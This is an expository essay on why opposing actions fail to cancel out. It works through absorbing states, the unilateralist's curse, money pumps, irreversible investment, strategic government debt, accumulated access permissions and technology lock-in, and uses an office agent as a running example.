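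We therefore can't predict how fast a quantity will grow just from knowing that it never decreases. If each action loses something, growth is linear. If each action is fully reversible and only the records are permanent, growth is much slower, and a large part of the cancellation claim still holds.

### Absorbing states

A single step can make a change permanent if it takes a process into an absorbing state, which is a state the process cannot leave. An office enters one if its agent revokes the only account that can restore accounts and no outsider can restore that account either.

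Suppose each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to such a state. The chance of avoiding it for 10,000 requests is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the office has a 63% chance of having entered it by then. After 30,000 requests, that chance is 95%. This is true however well the other requests cancel out. A clean record isn't very reassuring either, because an office with this risk has a 61% chance of getting through its first 5,000 requests without entering such a state.

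Few real actions are so final, but many leave fewer options. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that in work with many steps, an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later.

A fair walk can also end in an absorbing state, which it cannot leave. Suppose two departments share 100 desks, one starting with 20 and the other with 80. Each week one desk moves from one department to the other, with equal chances in each direction, and a department with no desks left closes for good. Komjáthy and Peres (2015) work through this problem, known as the gambler's ruin, in *Topics in Markov chains*. A department that starts with *k* of the *n* desks has a *k*/*n* chance of ending up with all of them, and this takes *k*(*n* − *k*) steps on average, whichever department wins. The smaller department therefore has an 80% chance of closing, and the average time until one of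 the two closes is 1,600 weeks.

The department that starts with 20 of the 100 desks has an expected 20 desks throughout, because the steps are symmetric. This matches its 20% chance of ending up with all 100. The average change is therefore zero, as the cancellation claim would predict, yet one department always ends up with all the desks and the other permanently ceases to exist.

### Equal percentages do not cancel

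Many quantities change by percentages, and an increase and a decrease of the same percentage do not cancel. If one committee raises a budget by 10% and another cuts it by 10%, the budget ends at 99% of its original size (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). After 100 such pairs, it is at about 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The order of the raises and cuts does not matter.

Each step here is easy to reverse, since a cut of about 9.1% would undo a raise of 10%. The budget shrinks because the second committee cuts by the same percentage as the raise, which is a larger amount. The same number of smaller changes would do far less damage. With raises and cuts of 1%, the budget would still be at 99% of its original level after 100 pairs.

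When chance decides whether each change is a raise or a cut, the average result differs from the typical one. Suppose each of a large number of budgets rises or falls by 10% with equal probability, 200 times. Their average stays at the original level, because each step adds as much as it removes on average. But the middle budget falls to about 37% of its original level, and a few very large ones keep the average up. Most of the budgets therefore shrink, even though the changes average out to zero across the whole group.

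### When the order of the steps matters

On a line, the final position depends only on the numbers of left and right steps. In other settings the order matters too, even though each step can be exactly reversed. If someone turns the top of a Rubik's cube, then the right side, then turns the top back and then the right side back, the cube is still scrambled. Turning the right side back before the top would have restored it.

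The extreme case is a four-branched tree, a network in which four roads meet at every junction and no route forms a loop. It can be described with two kinds of step, each with an exact inverse, as *Multifractal spectrum of branching random walks on free groups* (2024) does for trees in general. A walker picks one of the four roads at random at each junction, so every step is as likely as the step that would undo it. The walker can return to the start only by undoing its steps in reverse order.

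At every junction of the tree except the start, three roads lead further away and one leads back, so a random walker's distance from the start grows by an average of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 per step. Komjáthy and Peres give the general rule as (*d* − 2)/*d* for a tree with *d* branches at each junction. After 10,000 steps the walker is about 5,000 steps from the start, compared with about 100 on a square grid, which also has four roads at every junction. The chance of ever returning to the start on the tree after the first step is one in three. A step north on the grid cancels an earlier step south whatever happened in between, whereas a step back on the tree cancels only the latest step not already cancelled.

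*Large deviations for random walks on free products of finitely generated groups* (2020) traces the study of walks like these to Harry Kesten's work in the 1960s. Komjáthy and Peres present a later theorem by Kaimanovich, Vershik and Varopoulos, which shows that the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps if and only if early steps have a permanent influence. On the tree, a walker has a 75% chance of ending up for good in the branch it entered first, compared with 25% if the first step had no influence. On a line, the walker's position after a very long time gives essentially no information about the first step.

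Office work falls somewhere between the grid and the tree. Changes to two unrelated folders can be undone in any order, as on the grid, but a change to a document that colleagues have since revised is more like a step on the tree, because a clean undo would first have to remove their revisions. How much of an agent's work is like this is an empirical question. The half-step figure is an upper extreme for four equally likely steps, not an estimate for real work.

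Komjáthy and Peres also describe an intermediate case, in which a lamplighter walks at random and sometimes switches the lamp where he stands. Restoring the original state means switching off every lit lamp and walking back. On a line or a square grid, the number of steps this would take grows more slowly than the number he has already taken, but in three dimensions it grows in proportion to that number. Each lamp is easy to switch back, but in three dimensions he keeps reaching new lamps and never returns to many of the old ones. Similarly, an agent that keeps moving on to new files, accounts and customers may leave a growing number of reversible changes that nobody goes back to reverse.

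### When any one actor can take the step

A single step can also be more likely than it should be if several people can take it and none can undo it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, *N* actors all want to do what is best for everyone. Each independently estimates the value of an initiative and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of judging it worthwhile, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

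Suppose ten departments can each tell an agent to delete a unique archive that ought to be kept, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking it useless. The chance that at least one has it deleted is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all ten judge it afresh on five occasions, the chance rises to about 92%.

The errors in this model are symmetric, so they cancel out in the average. But an action that needs only one supporter depends on the highest estimate, not the average, and the highest estimate gets further above the true value as the group grows. When a hundred people guess a weight and their average is off by about one kilogram, the highest guess will be about 25 kilograms too high.

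Mistakes last longer when they are harder to reverse. Bostrom and colleagues say that the problem is worse for irreversible initiatives than for those that others can undo, which may waste resources or lead to a tug-of-war between people who disagree. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this, and one was enough for the rabbits to multiply and destroy large areas of farmland.

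The curse can also favour inaction. When a group needs unanimous agreement, any member can block a good initiative by mistake, and the same formula applies. Requiring all ten departments to approve a deletion would make a wrongful deletion almost impossible. But if each department also had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a justified deletion, at least one would block it 40% of the time. The bias favours whatever outcome a single actor can bring about alone, and it lasts only if the others can't reverse that outcome.

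Two assumptions make the 40% figure higher than it might be in practice. One is that the actors rely on their own judgement and ignore what the others' inaction suggests. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rational actor would take this inaction into account, because their decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably have doubts. In the post's model of fifteen actors whose impressions are each 75% accurate, an actor with a favourable impression should go ahead only about 15% of the time. This cuts the chance of a harmful action from 99% to about 43%, but the group also misses a beneficial one about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

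The other assumption is that the departments' errors are independent. If all ten departments made the same mistakes, the chance of deletion would be 5%, not 40%. AI systems seem likely to share some errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure can't be put into the formula because it doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time, and on a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

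Shared errors can help or hurt a team. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) introduced artificial errors into the cooperative card game Hanabi and found that shared errors helped teams with only one life but hurt where damage compounded. The first result fits the arithmetic, because when one mistake is enough to end the game, it is better for the team's mistakes to coincide than to be spread over many occasions.

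Some critics reject the word "curse". *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* relies on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that unilateral action has often turned out well, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that acting too readily may have offset too much deference to authority. This dispute is about whether the actions do harm, and it doesn't change the result that a step many people can take and none can reverse is more likely to happen than the typical person's judgement would suggest.

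### Decay and the plateau

The most serious objection is that few changes last. Subscriptions lapse, information goes out of date, equipment wears out and administrators clear away old permissions. The results of earlier steps may therefore disappear on their own, even if attempts to reverse them fail.

In the office where 90% of removals work, the number of records drifts upward by 0.05 per request. If each extra record also has a 0.1% chance of expiring between one request and the next, then with *x* extra records, an average of 0.001 × *x* expire per request. Growth stops when expiry matches the drift, at *x* = 0.05/0.001, or 50. The number gets halfway there after about 700 requests and then levels off, with a scatter of about 22. There are about 50 extra records after either 10,000 or 100,000 requests, whereas without expiry there would be 500 and 5,000.

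This is a large reduction from a rate of decay that hardly anyone would notice. It also quantifies the argument that people push back harder the further things move against them, since effective pushback has the same effect as decay. A defender of the cancellation claim can therefore accept everything above about drift and still deny that it leads to any particular outcome.

Even at the plateau, the office has 50 more records than it would have if reversals were reliable, and this excess will remain for as long as the work continues. The plateau equals the drift divided by the rate of decay, so slow decay can make it very high. It also depends on how fast the agent works, because subscriptions lapse with time, regardless of how many requests the agent handles. If the agent handles ten times as many requests per month, the decay between requests falls to 0.01% and the plateau rises from 50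 to 500.

The surplus always levels off if removal increases in proportion to it, but a fixed rate of removal may not be enough. Suppose a clerk deletes one surplus record for every 25 requests, however large the surplus is. The drift falls from 0.05 to 0.01 per request, so the surplus grows more slowly but still without limit. If the clerk deletes more than the drift adds, the surplus stays small. For a walk that tends downward but cannot fall below zero, Finch shows that even the highest level reached grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps. A fixed rate of removal therefore either keeps the surplus small or fails in the long run, and a modest increase in the drift can be enough to make a successful rate fail.

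Removal can also weaken as a quantity grows. In the urn models that economists use to study lock-in, each gain makes the next more likely, so the process moves away from its starting point.

A mixture of lasting and temporary changes behaves like the temporary ones at first and the lasting ones later. Suppose a tenth of the extra records never expire. The temporary records level off at 45, while the permanent ones increase by 0.005 per request. After 1,000 requests there are only 5 permanent records, and most of the surplus is temporary. After 10,000 requests there are 50, slightly more than the temporary ones, and after 100,000 there are 500. A prediction based on the average decay rate measured early would wrongly show the surplus leveling off.

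The same agent can therefore cause one quantity to level off and another to grow without limit. The number of unused permissions may level off if the company reviews them every year, because each review removes more when there are more to remove. The number of unique documents that the agent has deleted without a backup can only rise, because no later review can restore them.

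## Money spent and resources acquired

A year of conflicting requests can permanently use up money as well as unique documents. Each change of mind may cost money, even if everything else returns to its earlier state.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the buyer wants, that leaves the buyer with the original item and less money. Suppose someone prefers a portrait to a landscape, an abstract to the portrait, and the landscape to the abstract. They will pay a dollar to swap any painting for one they prefer. Starting with the landscape, they pay for the portrait, then the abstract, then the landscape again, and end up with the same painting and three dollars less.

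Few people have preferences like this, but a group can have them whenever its members disagree. Suppose three departments vote on which painting to rent for a shared lobby.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Abstract | Portrait | Landscape |
| Legal | Portrait | Landscape | Abstract |
| Accounts | Landscape | Abstract | Portrait |

Each department ranks the paintings consistently, but two of the three prefer the portrait to the landscape, two prefer the abstract to the portrait, and two prefer the landscape to the abstract. An agent that makes every swap with majority support will keep cycling through the three paintings for as long as the gallery offers swaps. Each full cycle returns the agent to the painting it started with and costs three dollars.

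Whether a series of trades wastes money depends on what the trader wants. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week for its user. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally switches to an evening-only membership to save $1. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that seems worse than the original $5 one. This could be exactly what the assistant wanted, if it likes agreeing to things. It is a waste if the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison.

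One reply is that an agent that looks ahead will refuse to complete the cycle of trades. Suppose the departments know that the gallery will offer the portrait, then the abstract, then the landscape, and will stop as soon as they refuse an offer. If they accept the abstract, they will then vote to replace it with the landscape, which they like less than the portrait. So they accept the portrait, refuse the abstract and spend one dollar on a painting that the majority prefers to the original.

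This works only because a refusal ends the offers. Suppose instead that the gallery visits three times and always offers the next painting in the circle, even after a refusal. On the last visit, the departments will accept because there are no later offers to consider. On the second visit, accepting will leave them two places further round the circle and refusing will leave them one, so they accept. On the first visit, accepting leads back to the landscape and refusing leads to the abstract. The majority prefers the landscape enough to pay the extra dollar, so they accept again. Although they foresee every step, they pay three dollars in total and end up with the painting they already had.

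An agent could save the money by binding itself to refuse all swaps, or by changing its preferences, which Grace expects to be common. She thinks an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a figure such as twelve than to develop an elaborate new taste. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and points out that humans are still inconsistent. The pressure may be even weaker in the office, because no single department has inconsistent preferences to correct.

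### The resale gap

A money pump requires a trader who keeps making the right offers. Ordinary buying and selling can lose money without such a trader, because a used item often sells for less than it cost, a difference called the resale gap.

Suppose a machine costs $1,000 new and resells for $600. A firm will buy one if it expects more than $1,000 of use from it, and will sell one if it expects less than $600. If the expected use is worth $800, a firm that has the machine will keep it and a firm without one won't buy it. Two firms with the same prospects can therefore own different amounts of equipment because their pasts differ. Economists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis.

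The gap makes round trips costly but also rarer. If the machine's value to the firm stays between $700 and $900, the firm neither buys nor sells, so it loses nothing to the gap. The office agent that bought and returned chairs lost money each time because it carried out each request without considering whether the opposite one was likely to follow. An owner who pays for both the purchase and the sale has a reason to consider whether a purchase is likely to be reversed.

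### Capital that follows the highest demand so far

*The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (Abel and Eberly, 1995) studies the extreme case, in which a firm can buy capital such as machinery but can never sell it. Demand for the firm's product fluctuates, and the paper compares the firm with an otherwise identical one that can resell its capital at the full purchase price.

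Let *X* be demand and *K* a firm's capital. One more unit of capital brings in *h*(*X*/*K*)^*γ* a year, where *h* is a constant that depends on wages and technology. The exponent *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly this return falls as *K* grows. The firm that can resell needs each unit to earn only the interest on its price, *rb*, where *r* is the interest rate and *b* is the price. It buys and sells continuously to keep the return at that level, so its capital is always a fixed multiple of current demand.

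The firm that cannot resell buys only when the return would otherwise rise above some required level *c*. Setting *h*(*X*/*K*)^*γ* equal to *c* gives *K* = (*h*/*c*)^(1/*γ*) × *X* whenever it buys. If demand then falls, the firm has more capital than it wants, and it buys again only when demand passes its previous peak. Its capital at any time is therefore (*h*/*c*)^(1/*γ*) times the highest demand so far, as with the office that buys disks and never sells them.

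Abel and Eberly call the surplus a hangover effect, because the firm is left with capital it bought in better times and would now like to sell. They stress that this involves no irrationality, since the firm bought the right amount for the conditions it faced at the time.

The simple rule holds only if capital never wears out. If machines depreciated, the firm's capital would shrink between peaks, and the surplus would fade much as the expiring records did in the earlier example. The model also has a single firm with an infinite horizon that cares only about average profits. The firm can hire and dismiss workers freely and always pays the same price for capital. Demand changes by random percentages around a steady growth rate and is unaffected by the firm's actions.

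### Foresight and the option to wait

A firm that knows it cannot resell what it buys has a reason to buy less. Suppose a machine costs $100 and will earn either $20 a year or $4 a year forever, with equal chances. The firm will find out which after one year, and the interest rate is 10%. Earnings of $20 a year are worth $200 today and earnings of $4 a year are worth $40, so the machine is worth $120 on average. Buying it now brings an expected gain of $20.

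If the firm waits a year, it can choose to buy the machine only if the news is good. That gives it a 50% chance of a $100 gain in one year, which is worth about $45 today. Waiting is therefore worth $25 more than buying now, even though buying now would be profitable.

Waiting has no advantage if the firm can resell the machine for its full price. It could then buy now, collect a year's earnings and sell if the news is bad, for an expected gain of about $47. But buying now is only as good as waiting if the resale price is at least $96, so in this example a 5% loss on resale is enough to make the firm wait.

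Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher discussed it in 1974 for projects that would permanently alter the natural environment, and Claude Henry published a similar argument about irreversible decisions the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to firms in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. According to Abel and Eberly's summary of this literature, irreversibility raises the expected return a firm should require before undertaking a project, and more uncertainty raises it further.

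In Abel and Eberly's model, the firm's required return is *c* = *rb*(1 − *γ*/*α*). Here *α* is the negative solution of ½*σ*²*α*² + (*μ* − ½*σ*²)*α* − *r* = 0, where *μ* is the average growth rate of demand and *σ* measures how much demand varies. Since *α* is negative, *c* is higher than *rb*, the return required by a firm that can resell. They call the resulting reduction in purchases the user-cost effect.

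### Why neither effect always wins

A firm that cannot sell its capital requires a higher return, so it buys less at each new peak in demand than a firm that can sell. But it also keeps all its capital when demand falls, so it could end up with more or less capital than the other firm. To compare the two effects, Abel and Eberly divide the expected capital of the firm that cannot sell by that of the firm that can. The ratio is *C* × *H*, where *C* is the user-cost effect, from buying less, and *H* is the hangover effect, from keeping capital when demand falls.

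The user-cost factor is *C* = (1 − *γ*/*α*)^(−1/*γ*). It is always between 1/*e* (about 0.37) and 1, so foresight reduces capital by at most 63%. The hangover factor is the expected highest demand so far divided by expected current demand. It starts at 1, because a new firm has no past purchases, and approaches 1 + *σ*²/(2*μ*). Abel and Eberly assume *μ* is greater than ½*σ*², so this limit is always below 2.

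They give two cases with an interest rate of 10% and *γ* of about 0.25. The overall ratios in the last row are theirs, and the other results follow from their formulas.

| | Slower growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of demand, *μ* | 2.5% a year | 9% a year |
| Variability of demand, *σ* | 20% | 42% |
| Increase in required return | 11% | 23% |
| User-cost factor, *C* | 0.67 | 0.43 |
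| Long-run hangover factor, *H* | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Long-run capital compared with a firm that can resell | 1.204 | 0.858 |

When *γ* is low, the return to extra capital falls slowly, so a small increase in the required return causes a large cut in capital. In the slower-growth case, the firm starts with a third less capital than its counterpart. The hangover effect grows as the firm passes through more peaks and slumps, and after about 13 years its expected capital exceeds its counterpart's. In the faster-growth case, it never catches up.

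Greater uncertainty strengthens both the hangover effect and the user-cost effect, so it can raise or lower the long-run ratio. With an interest rate of 5% and demand growth of 3% a year, a slight increase in uncertainty raises the ratio when *σ* is 10% or 15% but lowers it when *σ* is 20%. Faster demand growth always lowers the ratio, because it weakens the hangover effect more than the user-cost effect. A higher interest rate raises the ratio, because the firm cares less about being unable to sell in the distant future.

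In many cases the two effects almost offset each other. When Abel and Eberly varied *σ* with an interest rate of 5% and growth of around 3%, the long-run ratio stayed within about 1.5% of 1. It would be hard to tell from the average amount of capital alone that the firm couldn't sell any of it. It might be easier to tell from capital per worker, which is always higher on average for the firm that cannot sell, because that firm can dismiss workers in a slump but must keep its machines.

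The model therefore weakens the case that irreversible purchases lead to accumulation. Both firms' expected capital eventually grows at the same rate as demand, so being unable to sell changes how much capital a firm is expected to hold, but not how fast that amount grows in the long run. This result depends on demand that already tends to grow. If demand instead followed a fair random walk, a firm that bought a fixed fraction less at every peak would still accumulate capital, though less of it.

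### Borrowing when an opponent may decide next

The firm buys cautiously because it will be left with any surplus. A government that may lose office has less reason for caution, since some of the cost of its decisions will fall on projects it doesn't value. Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990) examines governments that alternate in office and disagree about how to divide spending between two public goods. Each government uses debt to influence what its successors can do.

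Suppose one party values only parks and the other only roads. The government receives 100 in each of two periods, can borrow without interest in the first, and must repay any debt in the second. A party's benefit in each period is the square root of the amount spent on its own project, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The party in office in the first period has a 50% chance of staying in office for the second.

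If the first government borrows *B*, it can spend 100 + *B* now, leaving 100 − *B* for whoever governs next. Its expected benefit is √(100 + *B*) + ½√(100 − *B*). The second term is halved because there is an even chance that the other party will govern next and spend the money on something worthless to the first. Borrowing one more unit adds 1/(2√(100 + *B*)) to the benefit now and takes 1/(4√(100 − *B*)) from the expected benefit later. These are equal when 100 + *B* = 4(100 − *B*), which gives *B* = 60. The first government therefore spends 160 and leaves 40.

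A government certain to stay in office would borrow nothing, because spending 100 in each period gives it the largest total benefit. With a chance *p* of staying, it borrows 100(1 − *p*²)/(1 + *p*²), which is about 10 at *p* = 0.9 and 100 if it is certain to lose. These amounts depend on how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines. If the benefit were the logarithm of spending, a government with a one-half chance of staying would borrow about 33.

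The parties borrow in this example because they want different projects. Whether the parks party or the roads party governed first, it would borrow 60. If both wanted the same project, neither would borrow. If each government had to give a quarter of its spending to the other party's project, the first would borrow only about 23. Alesina and Tabellini likewise find that debt is larger when governments disagree more and when the current one is less likely to win re-election.

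If neither party knows who will govern first, and each has a one-half chance of governing in each period, each can expect a total benefit of 10 if the budget always balances, but only about 9.5 if the first government borrows 60. Both would therefore gain from a binding rule against borrowing, but whichever party took office first would gain by breaking it.

A different kind of disagreement can move debt in opposite directions. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that a government wanting more will replace it. By cutting taxes and borrowing, it leaves its successor with debts to pay and less money to spend. Spending ends up between the levels that the two governments would choose if each stayed in power. Borrowing this way makes future taxes too high compared with present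 ones, so the conservative government borrows more only if it is stubborn, meaning that it cares more about getting its preferred level of spending than about spreading taxes evenly over time.

A left-wing government has the opposite incentive. If it expects to lose, it can raise taxes and pay off debt to make it easier for its conservative successor to spend. Alternating governments that disagree about how much to spend could therefore partly cancel out each other's effects on the debt. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, where governments disagree about what to buy, both push the debt up.

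### What happened to government debt

Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested both predictions on 277 Swedish municipalities, which held seven elections between 1976 and 1994 on the same schedule and under the same national rules. Nobody recorded how likely each local government thought it was to lose, so he started with whether it actually lost, then used how often power changed hands in each municipality to estimate the risk of defeat.

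Right-wing governments that were certain to lose accumulated an estimated 15% more debt than those certain to stay, while left-wing governments certain to lose accumulated 11% less. Persson and Svensson predicted this pattern, which contradicts the prediction that every government facing defeat will borrow more. Taken at face value, a 15% increase followed by an 11% decrease leaves debt about 2% higher, so most of the strategic borrowing would cancel out.

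The method assumes that municipalities where power often changes hands don't have unusual amounts of debt for some other reason. Pettersson Lidbom accounted for earlier debt, population, income and the proportions of young and old residents. He also tested for other lasting differences between municipalities and didn't detect any, although the test may have missed some.

National data give less support to either theory. Lambertini (2003), in *Are Budget Deficits Used Strategically?*, used opinion polls to estimate whether American presidents' parties expected to keep the White House between 1960 and 1995. She found no evidence that the prospect of losing affected the budget balance. She also found none in data on sixteen industrialized countries from 1960 to 1992, whether she used estimated chances of a change of government or actual changes.

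Lambertini also checked whether conservative and liberal governments spend money on different things, as a closely related model by Tabellini and Alesina assumes. Conservative governments did not spend noticeably more on defence, nor did liberal ones on social security and welfare. If parties spend money in much the same way, they have little reason to use debt to limit each other's spending. Her result may therefore mean that governments had little incentive to borrow strategically, not that they would ignore a strong incentive.

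Pettersson Lidbom knew of four earlier studies, including one by Lambertini, none of which found systematic evidence of strategic debt. He argued that the United States has held too few national elections for a good test and that countries differ too much to be combined. His own sample avoids both problems, but it covers only local governments in one country, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. This evidence suggests that opposed governments sometimes use debt against each other, but it provides little sign that their disagreement steadily increases debt.

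### Access rights that nobody gives back

Permission to use a computer system is also a resource that people acquire. Unlike a machine with no buyer, it is easy to dispose of, since an administrator can revoke it in seconds. But keeping it requires almost nothing of the holder, while asking for it again could mean waiting for approval. Keeping it therefore has option value, which gives the holder a reason to keep a permission they may never use.

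A firm that cannot resell its machines still pays for each one, which limits how many it buys. Staff who request access usually pay nothing, so the user-cost effect has no equivalent for them. If approval is slow, staff who think ahead may even request more access than they need now, in case they need it later. The caution would have to come from whoever grants the access and might have to deal with its misuse.

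Permissions can also accumulate faster than capital, because they are not interchangeable. A firm can reuse spare machines when demand recovers, but an agent that needs to edit a website cannot use its permission to read payroll records. If nobody revokes old permissions, the agent keeps one for every system it has ever needed, and the total can exceed the most it needed at any one time.

Suppose an agent needs five systems each month, picked at random from a company's 200, and keeps permission to use each one. A resource that matched its highest demand would stay at five, but the agent would have permission to use an expected 200 × (1 − 0.975^*m*) systems after *m* months, or about 52 after a year and 120 after three years. The growth slows only because fewer systems are left to add. If each permission expired after three months without use, the agent would typically have between 15 and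 20. These numbers assume that the agent's needs vary at random, and an agent that did the same job every month would add no permissions after the first month.

A company can measure its real surplus of permissions by comparing those it has granted with records of those that people and software use. The records must cover a long enough period to include rare uses, such as preparing the annual accounts. Administrators hesitate to revoke old permissions partly because of these rare uses. If they remove a permission that somebody still needs, they will hear about it quickly, whereas an unnecessary one usually causes no trouble until someone misuses it.

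## Positions that become entrenched: laws, offices and standards

An old permission can last for years because nobody notices it, but a position can also last because people want to keep it. Suppose a company creates the post of records manager. The manager will attend the meetings where the company decides whether it still needs the post. Other departments will write procedures that send documents to the manager, and these will have to be rewritten if the post is abolished. By then, the people who opposed the post will be busy with other disputes.

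A records manager is easy to remove on the first day but becomes harder to remove each month, whereas a file deleted without a backup is permanently lost from the start. Economists call a process self-reinforcing if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Such a process can produce lasting change even when neither side has an advantage at the start.

### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of self-reinforcement is an urn named after George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

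After the first draw, two of the three balls have the colour that came up, so that colour has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Two blacks are equally likely, which leaves a 1/3 chance of one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws, red is equally likely to have come up any number of times from 0 to 100. A hundred tosses of a fair coin have a 96% chance of giving between 40 and 60 heads, but the urn has only a 21% chance of giving between 40 and 60 reds.

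On average, a draw leaves the urn's share of red balls unchanged. If a share *x* of its *N* balls is red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability *x*, so the expected share afterwards is (*xN* + *x*)/(*N* + 1), which equals *x*. But the more balls the urn holds, the less one more can change the share. The first ball added moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level largely determined by the early draws. If the first ball drawn is red, there is a 75% chance that red will eventually have a permanent majority, and if the first three are red, the chance is 94%.

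Across many separate urns, the average share of red is still one half, so the cancellation claim is true of the whole collection even though most individual urns end up far from an even split. Similarly, a thousand offices that each choose a filing system partly by chance may show no overall preference. But an industry that needs a single shared standard gets only one outcome, so no others can balance it.

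### Competing technologies

In Pólya's urn, the minority colour always has some chance of being drawn. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article on competing technologies how one technology can take over completely.

Suppose half of all buyers think technology A is worth $95 more than technology B, and the other half think the reverse. They arrive one at a time in random order. Each buyer of a technology makes it worth $10 more to every later buyer, perhaps because more people know how to repair it. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B follows a fair random walk. But if A gets ten buyers ahead, its larger following is worth $100, which outweighs the $95 preference for B. Everyone then buys A, and its lead can only grow.

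A lead of ten purchases is an absorbing state, and one of the technologies is certain to reach it, because a fair random walk eventually moves ten steps from its start. By the gambler's ruin formula, this takes an average of 10 × 10, or 100, purchases. Weaker self-reinforcement delays the takeover. If each earlier buyer adds only $1, a technology needs a lead of 96, which takes an average of 9,216 purchases, and a third technology may have replaced both by then.

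The result depends on how buyers respond to a lead. If earlier purchases don't affect later ones, each technology ends up with about half the market, as the cancellation claim predicts. If each purchase makes a technology less attractive, for example because its users compete for the same scarce parts, a technology that gets too far ahead will lose buyers to its rival. Arthur found that neither case leads to a takeover. A takeover also requires that the benefit of a larger following keep growing until it outweighs buyers' preferences. If the benefit levels off before then, both technologies can survive.

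### The dispute over lock-in

Lock-in occurs when people keep using a technology because others use it or because they have already adapted to it. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In a 1985 article, the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. He regarded the layout as inferior to the one August Dvorak patented in 1936.

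Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that a wartime US Navy test that favoured Dvorak's layout was badly controlled, and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that if a standard is bad enough to be worth replacing, somebody can make money by replacing it.

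Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism is strongest against the claim that people remain stuck with a worse technology when switching would be worth the cost, and weaker against the claim that early choices last. A keyboard that millions of people had learned would be hard to replace even with an equally good one, and the claim that opposing actions may not cancel out doesn't depend on which keyboard is better. Their argument does imply a limit on how bad a lasting choice is likely to be.

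Even a standard that everyone depends on can change if everyone switches together. Sweden's government moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967, which no single driver could have done, although voters had rejected the idea by a large majority in 1955. Famous cases can't show how common lock-in is, since people write about standards like the keyboard layout because they lasted. Elections and laws provide better evidence because they also leave a record of what happened to the losing side.

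### How long a narrow election victory lasts

*Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (Fowler and Hall, 2015) studied elections to the US Congress from 1946 to 2010 and to state legislatures from 1972 to 2010. Comparing all the districts that elected Republicans with all those that elected Democrats would mostly reveal differences between their voters. Fowler and Hall therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in later results where a candidate's share of the vote crosses 50%. Districts just above and just below that point should otherwise be alike, so the jump measures the effect of winning.

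In the House of Representatives, a party that barely won a seat was 49 percentage points more likely to win it at the next election than if it had barely lost. The effect then faded, but more slowly than it would have if each result influenced only the next one. In that case, 49% of the remaining effect would carry over from each election to the next.

| Elections later | Effect on the party's chance of winning the seat | Prediction if each election passes on 49% | Effect on how the seat's representative votes, as a share of the original effect |
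|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 49 points | 43% |
| 2 | 34 points | 24 points | 28% |
| 3 | 24 points | 12 points | 21% |
| 5 | 9 points | 3 points | 7% |

Fowler and Hall interpret the difference between the second and third columns as a sign that the advantage of holding office grows with seniority. That would be self-reinforcement, but differences between districts could produce similar figures. If 70% of the effect survived each election in seven districts out of ten, and the effect disappeared at once in the other three, the averages would be 49, 34 and 24 points at the first three elections and 12 at the fifth, even though nobody's advantage grew.

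The advantage seems to belong to the person holding the seat, not to the party. It fades much faster in states with legislative term limits. It lasts longer when the original election had no incumbent, probably because the winner tends to be younger and has more elections ahead. Its duration also varies by institution. In the lower chambers of state legislatures, Fowler and Hall could still detect an effect twelve elections later, which usually means 24 years.

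Representatives do not seem to move closer to their voters' views over time. A Republican who barely won a House seat was 39 points more likely to cast a conservative vote than a Democrat who barely won a similar one. If representatives gradually adapted to their districts, this difference would shrink faster than the party's hold on the seat. The two declined at nearly the same rate, so any adaptation was small. Even in strongly partisan districts, a narrow win by the other party still affected the results three or four elections later.

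Fowler and Hall do not know why voters keep re-electing representatives who do not match their views. They doubt that experienced members bring home more federal money, because they found no evidence of this in separate research. They suspect that many voters know little about how their representative votes and treat incumbency as a sign of competence.

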